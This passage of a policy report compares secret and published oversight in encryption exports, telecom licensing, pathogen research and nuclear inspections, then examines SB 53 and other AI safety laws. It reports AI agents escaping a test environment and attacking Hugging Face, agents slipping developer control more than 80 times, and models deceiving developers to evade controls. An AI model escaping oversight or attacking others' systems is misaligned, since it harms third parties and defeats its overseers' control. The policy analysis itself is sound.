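In 1997, Ed Appel of the National Security Council warned that widespread encryption would make it "impossible for law enforcement to function", according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). The warning looked wrong for years. The Mercatus Center (2016) counted 32,539 wiretap orders from 2001 to 2014, and encryption was involved in only 147 of them and defeated investigators in 15. But in 2025, investigators encountered encryption in 525 of 1,735 authorised wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486, about 28 per cent of the total, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

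Part of the feared harm therefore did occur, more than a decade late. The figures may understate it, because they do not cover the NSA's work abroad and because police may not request a wiretap they expect to be unreadable. However, this harm came from the spread of encryption, which Americans could always use at home, not from publication of the export rules. The government could have published equally clear rules that were much stricter.

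### Team Telecom

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses telecommunications companies in the United States. For decades, it referred applications involving foreign owners to an informal group of security and law-enforcement agencies known as Team Telecom. The agencies looked for risks such as espionage and could ask the FCC to refuse a licence or attach conditions.

The group had no deadlines. Kelley Drye's *President Formalizes Executive Agency Review of FCC Applications and Licenses* reports that reviews often took nine months and sometimes much longer. After answering the agencies' questions, a company might hear nothing for long stretches. The FCC, which had to make the final decision, also could not see how the review worked or even whether it was still going on. In Morgan Lewis' *How Team Telecom Can Conduct Faster Reviews in No-Risk Cases* (2023), a lawyer who helped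 write the later reform recalled that the recommendation to refuse China Mobile a licence took many years.

Most of the complaints came from companies and their lawyers, who objected to the delay and uncertainty. They had a commercial interest in faster approvals, but the security agencies also had reason to want a better process, because a slow review is a poor safeguard if a risky company is already operating under a licence.

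In April 2020, President Trump's Executive Order 13913 made Team Telecom a formal committee. It gave the committee 120 days for a first review and another 90 for difficult cases. Crowell & Moring's *President Issues Executive Order Formalizing Team Telecom and Executive Branch Review* notes that the order also required an intelligence assessment of every application and a written analysis for the FCC, and let the committee review existing licences. The FCC then wrote the time limits into its rules. It also expected the committee to send any tailored questions within 30 days, according to *FCC Unanimously Approves Initial Phase of Team Telecom Modernization*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

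These limits are weaker than they look because the 120 days begin only when the committee's chair decides that the applicant's answers are complete. Officials can delay the start by asking for more information. Standard questions were meant to reduce this problem by letting companies prepare their answers before applying. JD Supra lists five categories of these questions, beginning with corporate structure and shareholders.

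The FCC adopted the questions in October 2021, but they didn't take effect until August 23, 2024 (*Standard Team Telecom Questions Take Effect, Completing FCC's Modernization Effort*, 2024), because a law requires the White House budget office to approve government paperwork. Several generations of AI models would be released during a delay of almost three years, so this case is decent evidence for the worry that formal procedure cannot keep up with AI. A president could set deadlines much faster by order, as Trump did here.

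Publishing the procedure does not seem to have made the agencies lenient. Within days of the 2020 order, they recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom's authorisation to operate in the United States, and the FCC did so the following year. A hostile company might use the standard questions to rehearse its answers, but there is no public sign that this has weakened the reviews, and the intelligence assessments can stay classified.

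### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some scientists make viruses more contagious or more deadly to learn how natural strains might change. The American government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a framework for deciding which ones to fund. Anyone could read its criteria, which makes it more open than the AI review framework. But HHS did not publish the reviewers' names or most of their reasoning.

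A funding agency such as the National Institutes of Health first decided whether a project needed the extra review. The group had reviewed only four projects under the framework, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, by ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* reported that the government's biosecurity advisers thought agencies referred too few. U.S. Right to Know campaigns on this issue, but the small number is not in dispute. It could mean that few experiments were dangerous enough or that agencies avoided making referrals. Outsiders could not tell which, because agencies did not explain why they had not referred a project.

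The Covid-19 pandemic and the dispute over its origin brought these reviews much more attention. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Want Answers on Secretive Nature of HHS Research's Review Process* describes a 2022 letter to HHS in which leading House Republicans called the process overly secretive. According to The Federalist's *Secretive Committee On Risky Virus Research Should Be More Open, Chair Says* (2022), the letter reported that Chris Hassell, the review group's chairman and only publicly known member, had agreed that the group needed to be more transparent. The Office of Senator Rick Scott objected that the process was in effect voluntary, because agencies chose which of their own projects to refer.

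The advisers favoured confidentiality more than these politicians did. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) found that the group appeared to have the right expertise and that its process protected private information and encouraged open discussion. But it wanted more transparency, because the public had little reason to trust a review it could not see. Reviewers may speak more frankly in a closed meeting, but HHS could still publish the outcome and a short explanation afterwards.

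The government issued a broader policy on dangerous biological research in May 2024. A year later, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for such dangerous experiments in the meantime. In 2026, nine years after HHS published its framework, GAO (which audits federal agencies for Congress) reported that some HHS officials supported sharing general information about their risk reviews. GAO also supported this because it thought it would reassure the public, scientists and Congress.

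By then, politicians were also trying to restrict or ban the research itself. Secrecy may have contributed, since scientists had no public record of careful decisions to point to. But the argument over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory was so bitter that a more open review might not have changed much.

Publishing a detailed assessment might help someone make a pathogen, and naming the reviewers might expose them to threats. HHS could leave out laboratory methods and describe reviewers' qualifications without naming them. It has published too little for anyone to tell whether these precautions would be enough.

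### Confidential inspections of nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO sends teams of experienced plant staff to inspect each American nuclear plant, grades the plant, and gives its owner a confidential report. The public does not see the grades, but chief executives learn one another's at private meetings.

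In the best-known study, *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged this self-regulation a surprising success, and no American commercial reactor has melted down since the accident. He drew on more than a hundred interviews, according to a library summary of the book, and described safety practices before the accident as appalling. The title refers to the industry's fear that one more serious accident could ruin every company in it.

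INPO is the strongest case for undisclosed oversight because its secrecy had a clear purpose. A plant manager who expects a report to stay private has less reason to hide problems, and inspectors can be blunt without giving the plant's opponents material to use against it. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, credits INPO's success partly to inspectors who had run plants themselves and knew where problems were likely to be. He is scornful of the government's inspectors, so his comparison needs some caution.

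In the early 1990s, Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear project founded by Ralph Nader, obtained some of INPO's confidential reports. The reports described problems ranging from rusted reactor parts to unrealistic emergency exercises. The Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that fewer than half of these problems appeared in public reports by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

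Supporters of confidentiality can argue that INPO found more problems because its reports were private, while critics can argue that people living near the plants never heard about most of them. Both points are reasonable, though Critical Mass chose what to count and the NRC may have considered some of the faults minor. INPO withheld its findings from the public, but the NRC's inspectors had access to them.

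Critical Mass had also sued for INPO's reports on safety incidents. In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court in Washington let the NRC withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering information if officials released it. That reasoning gives some support to the government's refusal to release AI companies' customer lists, but not to its refusal to release the review framework, because the government wrote the framework itself.

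### What made INPO's secrecy work

INPO worked alongside a public regulator, the NRC. In its study of the two bodies, GAO explained that the NRC licenses plants, sets standards, inspects for compliance and fines companies that break the rules. A company that ignored INPO's advice risked trouble with the NRC, which could close its plant.

The threat of embarrassment among peers did not bring enough change at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the regulator closed it. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, made too few changes. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric's board a harsh assessment, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

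Some critics thought the NRC was too weak to deserve much credit. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. If the critics were right, INPO may have achieved more on its own than the comparison with a strong regulator suggests. But the NRC closed Peach Bottom that same year, so even a regulator that often gave way could frighten the industry.

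Insurance gave companies another reason to cooperate. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. Every company therefore had a financial interest in the safety of other companies' plants. Devanney adds that a plant could hardly get insurance without belonging to INPO and accepting its inspections, so companies had little real choice about joining.

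Peer pressure was also easier to apply in this industry. In the 1980s, most electricity companies were local monopolies, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without helping a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly and have good reason to hide how their systems work. They may both fear that another company's disaster would bring harsh laws on everyone, but they do not have to pay for one another's accidents.

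Even with these advantages, INPO missed damage that had built up over several years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the NRC. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. They were inspecting for cracks, as the NRC had pressed the owners of such reactors to do.

INPO's effect is also hard to separate from other changes after 1979. The NRC tightened its rules, and operators gained decades of experience. INPO probably made plants safer, given how consistently insiders and outside scholars credit it, but nobody can say by how much. INPO and the NRC still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international nuclear safety treaty.

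### Secret findings and secret rules

| Case | What outsiders could eventually read | What stayed secret | Known harm from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Criteria, deadline and appeal process | NSA methods and some reasons for refusal | None clearly due to the published rules |
| Team Telecom | Deadlines and standard questions | Intelligence assessments | None |
| Pathogen research | Criteria and a short account of four projects | Most members' names and most reasoning | None, but HHS published little |
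| Nuclear plants | The NRC's rules, reports and penalties | INPO's grades and reports | None shown after the leak to Critical Mass |

The encryption and telecommunications reforms are the closest precedents for publishing the procedural parts of the AI review framework. In both cases, security agencies worked for years without firm public deadlines, then accepted them while keeping their classified assessments. Neither reform led to a publicly known loss of secrets. This is a reason not to withhold the whole framework, although the framework may contain technical details that the telecommunications rules do not.

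INPO kept its plant inspection findings confidential, but the government's safety rules were public and the NRC could enforce them. The White House has withheld the rules themselves, and no federal AI regulator has powers like the NRC's. INPO is therefore a better model for the Accord's outside auditors than for withholding rules. The auditors could report privately to companies if a public authority also saw the reports and could act on them, but the Accord does not provide for that.

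The leak of INPO's reports is also weak evidence about the effects of routine publication. INPO kept inspecting plants afterwards, and nobody has shown that plant managers became less candid. But the managers may have treated the leak as a one-time event. If they had expected every report to be published, they might have told the inspectors less, and outsiders would have struggled to notice.

These cases cannot show how often secret review fails, because they became known largely through lawsuits, complaints, leaked documents and books, while a confidential review that worked smoothly might leave no public record. All four are American. The evidence on Team Telecom comes mostly from lawyers whose clients wanted quicker approvals, and much of the evidence for INPO comes from people inside the industry. If publishing a rule had helped a foreign spy, the government would probably have classified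 that fact, so the lack of known harm from publication is only moderately reassuring.

These disputes and reforms took years, but AI can change faster than that. A secret rule could cause harm before anyone had time to challenge it, and a published one could be out of date before it took effect.

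## The first published laws on frontier AI

In September 2025, California passed the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and by that September the governor who had signed it wanted something stronger. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union has regulated the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. These laws are public, so anyone can check what they require and leave out.

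### How SB 53 works

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers undergo outside audits, build a way to shut down their models, and face clearer liability for harm. Newsom feared that the bill would hold back innovation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach of "trust but verify". SB 53 follows that approach by having companies design and disclose their own safety measures and having the state check what they disclose.

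The law defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one counts as a large developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the main duties, and the strictest apply to these large developers.

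A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it uses national and international standards. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes an important change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's abilities, its limitations and the results of its risk assessments.

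Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though the law does not set a maximum level of risk. SB 53 therefore turns part of a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. California's attorney general can now sue over the breach itself, whereas before 2026 someone who thought a company had broken its framework had to look for a consumer-protection or negligence claim.

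Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

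A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers and lets those employees sue if it happens, but it covers only people whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer on another team might be the first to notice a problem but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

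### What California keeps confidential

Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months, and these are exempt too. Starting in 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that combines the incidents without identifying the companies.

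A developer can also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The developer must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

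Under California's law, the public knows who has to report, what and when, while officials receive the sensitive details privately. This is close to what critics of the White House's review framework have asked for. The law's confidentiality may still prove too broad. Customers could tell from a yearly total whether incidents were becoming more common, but not whether one company was responsible for most of them.

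### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow California's design. LaRoche (2026) explained in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that all three states require developers to report certain incidents and require companies with over $500 million in revenue and very large models to publish frameworks.

| Law | Starts | Main threshold | Outside audit |
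|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large-scale training and $500 million in revenue | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large-scale training and $500 million in revenue | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | Usually expected under the Code of Practice |

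New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first in the country to require outside auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but the audits do not begin until 2028. Anthropic has already undergone a voluntary review by METR.

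The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, although some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

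Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that signed this chapter have to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, then send a report on each covered model by the time they release it in Europe.

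The Code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European rules are more detailed than California's, but they may entitle the public only to a summary of a company's framework, while California's rules let the public read all of it except redactions.

Europe's penalties are also far larger. The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2, 2026, and four months is too short to judge whether the AI Office will be a strict regulator.

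### The incident that SB 53 missed

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law's deception category could arguably cover some escapes, but only if the model deceived its own developer and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

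This is a serious flaw, because legislators had foreseen the danger. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight. OpenAI therefore needed a plan for preventing such failures, but it did not have to report a failure to the state if nobody was hurt. Regulators want reports of near misses so they can learn from them before anybody is hurt.

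Because the law was public, people found the gap quickly. By late August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, was asking California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting.

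The panel he convened published recommendations on November 18 that revived much of the vetoed bill. It proposed cutting the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, expanding the range of reportable incidents, and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also recommended mandatory outside testing and giving the state power to shut down a dangerous model.

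Four months is fast for a government to produce a detailed proposal after an accident, but the proposal was not yet law, and legislators were not due back in Sacramento until December 7. Meanwhile, OpenAI had said it was strengthening its safeguards. The lawmakers behind the three state laws seem to accept that they cannot keep up. In early September, they asked the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent checks, because AI was likely to move faster than government. They also said a pact should not replace legislation.

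### What the state can verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that legislators can use to write later rules.

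This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the quality of what companies disclose. Ten months after the law took effect, Singer and colleagues were still discussing how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They concluded that California needed to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to evaluate models.

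So far, the law has relied more on trust than on verification. Companies write the frameworks, model reports and quarterly summaries, and SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections to check them. In 2026, Newsom signed two more laws to set standards for AI auditors and create a register of them, but neither requires a developer to hire one. LaRoche pointed out that the laws in all three states also don't specify what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence the company must keep. An agent's activity logs may be the only way to find out what it did, and a company might delete them before an investigator asks for them.

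It may also be hard to find experts who are independent of the companies. One of the Carnegie writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since gone to Anthropic, and one of the project's advisers, Dean Ball, is now at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The study disclosed all these moves, and it is good for the state to hire people who understand the technology. But the same small group may end up advising on the rules, enforcing them and working for the companies that must obey them.

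### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state claimed that OpenAI had violated a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. Neither claim was directly under SB 53.

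The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and assured the public it was testing models under strict control while ignoring signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed evidence in the weeks before the attack that its agents were misusing other organisations' computers, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If the state proves this, the case will show that a company's public safety promises can have legal consequences even without a special AI law.

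OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these cases may have been minor, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that they were not 80 cyberattacks. But the figure suggests that SB 53's definition of an incident may leave out a lot. The state learned the figure through an investigation, and it alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents.

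The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. According to the complaint, the company returned mostly public material and redacted messages. California could then go to court, which a government relying on voluntary cooperation could not have done.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His objection has some merit, since Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its models. If prosecutors pursue the company that publishes the most, others may publish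 less. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because companies would then also take a risk by staying silent.

The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the total could be much larger. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

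### Computing power as a threshold

Three of these objections to published AI laws concern the wording of the statutes. The oldest is that thresholds based on computing power go out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in the first year would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. It would then be far below California's threshold and only just above Europe's, though it would be just as dangerous. A year later it would be below both.

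A developer can also design a training run to stay just under the threshold. SB 53 partly addresses De Mooy's point about further training, because it counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training. But if a small amount of extra training adds a dangerous skill, counting it will add little to the total.

California's legislators knew the threshold might not last. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces their finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. An early draft would have let the attorney general update the definitions. The final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature each year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

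That may be adequate in California, where legislators pass hundreds of bills a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that it would be a bad model for Congress, because updating a federal law can take years even when people agree that it needs to change. The group wanted a federal agency to be able to adjust which models and incidents the law covers. The European Commission can already adjust its threshold.

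De Mooy would first screen models by computing power, then have officials look at what the model can do, how widely the company will deploy it, whether its weights will be public, and how later training has changed it. That seems better than relying on any single number. This more flexible threshold would be less predictable, give officials more discretion, and cost more to administer, and companies could dispute the results. But the government's classified review has to make similar judgements anyway.

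### Small firms and conflicting states

The costs of SB 53 fall mainly on companies that can afford them. The law normally doesn't cover a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, because the start-up hasn't trained a frontier model. A developer that has trained one but earns less than $500 million must publish model reports and report incidents, but it does not need a safety framework, and the law's fines apply only to large developers. The bigger danger may therefore be that the law requires too little of a small company with a very capable model.

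Mandatory audits could change this. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, has warned about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies by making it expensive to compete with them. OpenAI's support for stronger rules is consistent with this worry, though it would also be expected from a company that has just had a frightening accident. A revenue threshold protects small firms from the cost, but large companies can still shape the standards that small firms will have to meet when they grow.

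The AI Act may also limit European users' access to new models. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a GovAI report, Lidiard and colleagues noted that companies had sometimes released new models late in both places, or not at all. But the Act does not cover Britain, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

So far, the state laws differ mostly in paperwork, though companies also complain that the laws will conflict. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's normal 15-day deadline, and the three states use the same revenue threshold. SB 53 also lets California accept a federal reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

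The objection will become much stronger if states start controlling what companies may build. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that Newsom's panel proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors. OpenAI could file two versions of a safety report, but it could hardly limit its research in California and train the same model without limits for customers in Texas. One state's cap or shutdown order could therefore affect users everywhere, including people who cannot vote in that state.

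A federal law could settle this by overriding state laws, but states object when the federal government proposes to remove their rules without replacing them. In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, the California Attorney General's office said Bonta had joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in opposing such a provision in a defence bill. Congress could compromise by setting a minimum and letting states go beyond it. Companies would still face several sets of rules, but careless developers could not avoid the minimum by moving to another state.

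### How little a published law can ask

The best objection to SB 53 is that a company can obey it without being very safe. The law makes a developer follow its own framework but sets no minimum standard for what the framework must achieve. Before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues found that the best-scoring company met only 35 per cent of their criteria for managing risk, and nothing in the law would have required that company to reach 50 per cent.

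The duty to follow the framework could encourage weaker promises. A company that promises to stop training at a certain level of danger risks a fine if it carries on, and it can avoid that risk by promising only to "consider appropriate measures". Publication discourages this to some extent, because customers and journalists can see that one company has promised less than another. The company also has to explain any important change, though it could still legally lower its standard.

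Lobbying helps explain why the law requires so little. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. The formal-law claim, that only public regulation can make AI safe, therefore depends on statutes surviving the companies' influence on the people who write them.

Defenders of the law reply that detailed rules would have been worse. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument was strong in 2025, when few people would have known what detailed rules to write. It is weaker now that models have broken into real companies, because legislators have a better idea of which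 precautions to require.

Newsom's panel wants the state to set baseline standards for safety and security, with independent testing throughout a model's development. This would fix the main defect of SB 53, but it would depend heavily on the quality of the testers. A METR employee told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies to keep working with them. The panel therefore suggested that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

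Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own proposals, which the Russian technology site iXBT described in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic proposed paying evaluators from a common fund run by the state, which would remove the most obvious financial pressure on them. OpenAI wanted to separate yearly audits of whether a company follows its rules from technical reviews of whether its model is safe. The distinction is useful because a company could pass the audit even if its rules were inadequate.

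The two companies also disagreed about how to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic would let the attorney general ask a court to suspend the model's release, internal use or further development once independent evaluators had confirmed a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when necessary, but it pointed out that nobody can remotely switch off copies of a model whose weights are public. The panel's version is the quickest, since officials could order a shutdown themselves if a company refused to act.

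A court would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but agents can do a lot of damage in a few hours, and the Hugging Face attack was over within two and a half days. California could let officials act immediately and require them to justify the order to a judge soon afterwards.

### Prospects for a federal law

Several bills in Congress would put some of these ideas into federal law. De Mooy described the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 as an attempt to add the accountability that the White House's voluntary review lacks, through published information, independent audits and security testing. The bill uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, so that the executive branch would not be the only part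 of the federal government that knew.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators in the leading companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology has argued that testers need other tools to change what companies do. The Accord has the same weakness, since its auditors can report a problem but cannot make anyone fix it.

The November elections improved the chances of legislation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was reportedly rewriting it to expand incident reporting, require audits of recursive self-improvement, and override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

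President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans are interested, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. But Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as a "conspiracy". Democratic leaders had also not decided which committees would handle the subject.

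States may well act before Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expected states to move faster. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

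## Experiments and surveys on secrecy and public trust

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues that the worst failure of the White House's review framework is that it may not convince people that dangerous models are being caught, even if they are. In an article that Homeland Security Newswire republished, he wrote that the basic purpose of testing AI models is to build trust. A second opinion lets the public know whether a company's safety claims are sound, and helps a business that installs a model work out whether a later failure was its own mistake or a fault in the model.

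Outsiders cannot get this help from a review whose criteria and results they have not seen, but publishing both might not increase their trust. Researchers have tested how openness affects trust in schools, health services and regulators, and have found it less helpful than its advocates usually assume.

### Publishing reasons and opening meetings

Officials can decide in private and publish their reasons afterwards, or they can let people watch them decide. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011), a working paper that became a journal article in 2014, compared the two in a vignette experiment. Upper secondary school students each read a randomly chosen version of an invented story about a meeting where representatives of students and teachers set rules on mobile phones in class and on complaints against teachers. All participants then answered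 the same questions about how fair the procedure had been.

Two of the researchers, de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010), in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, described the five versions and the preliminary results.

| Version of the meeting | How fair students thought it was |
|---|---|
| Closed, no reasons given | Less fair than all the others |
| Closed, reasons given afterwards | In between |
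| Open by webcam, no extract shown | In between |
| Open by webcam, extract shows threats and bargaining | In between |
| Open by webcam, extract shows reasoned debate | Fairer than both closed versions and the webcam without an extract |

Explaining a private decision therefore worked about as well as opening the meeting, unless the students saw the representatives behaving admirably. Just knowing that the students could have watched added nothing. This supports De Mooy's proposal that officials should give written reasons after an AI review, but gives little support to letting outsiders sit in on the review. However, the draft reports which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were, and decisions about phone rules are very different from decisions about national security.

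De Fine Licht also ran an experiment on health care, in which ordinary citizens read a newspaper article saying that the authorities would stop paying for in vitro fertilisation and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. Some versions said that doctors had decided, others that politicians had, with or without advice from a panel of citizens. People trusted the health service most when their article didn't explain how the decision was made, even more than when they read a favourable account of the citizens' panel.

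De Fine Licht and Naurin suggested that people dislike being reminded of "taboo trade-offs", such as weighing health against money. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) reports a later experiment with 1,032 participants, in which openness was less effective at winning acceptance where human life was at stake. Officials who review AI models may have to make this kind of trade-off when deciding how large a risk of a deadly attack to accept for a useful product. A published threshold could make that choice explicit and upset people who had never thought about it.

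This is the best experimental evidence against Londoño's prediction, but the comparison is imperfect. The trusting group in the health experiment read a shorter article, and nobody told them that the authorities were refusing to say more. Anyone who follows the news about the review framework knows that the White House has refused to. The closest match is the closed school meeting with no reasons given, which students liked least.

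### The Netherlands and South Korea

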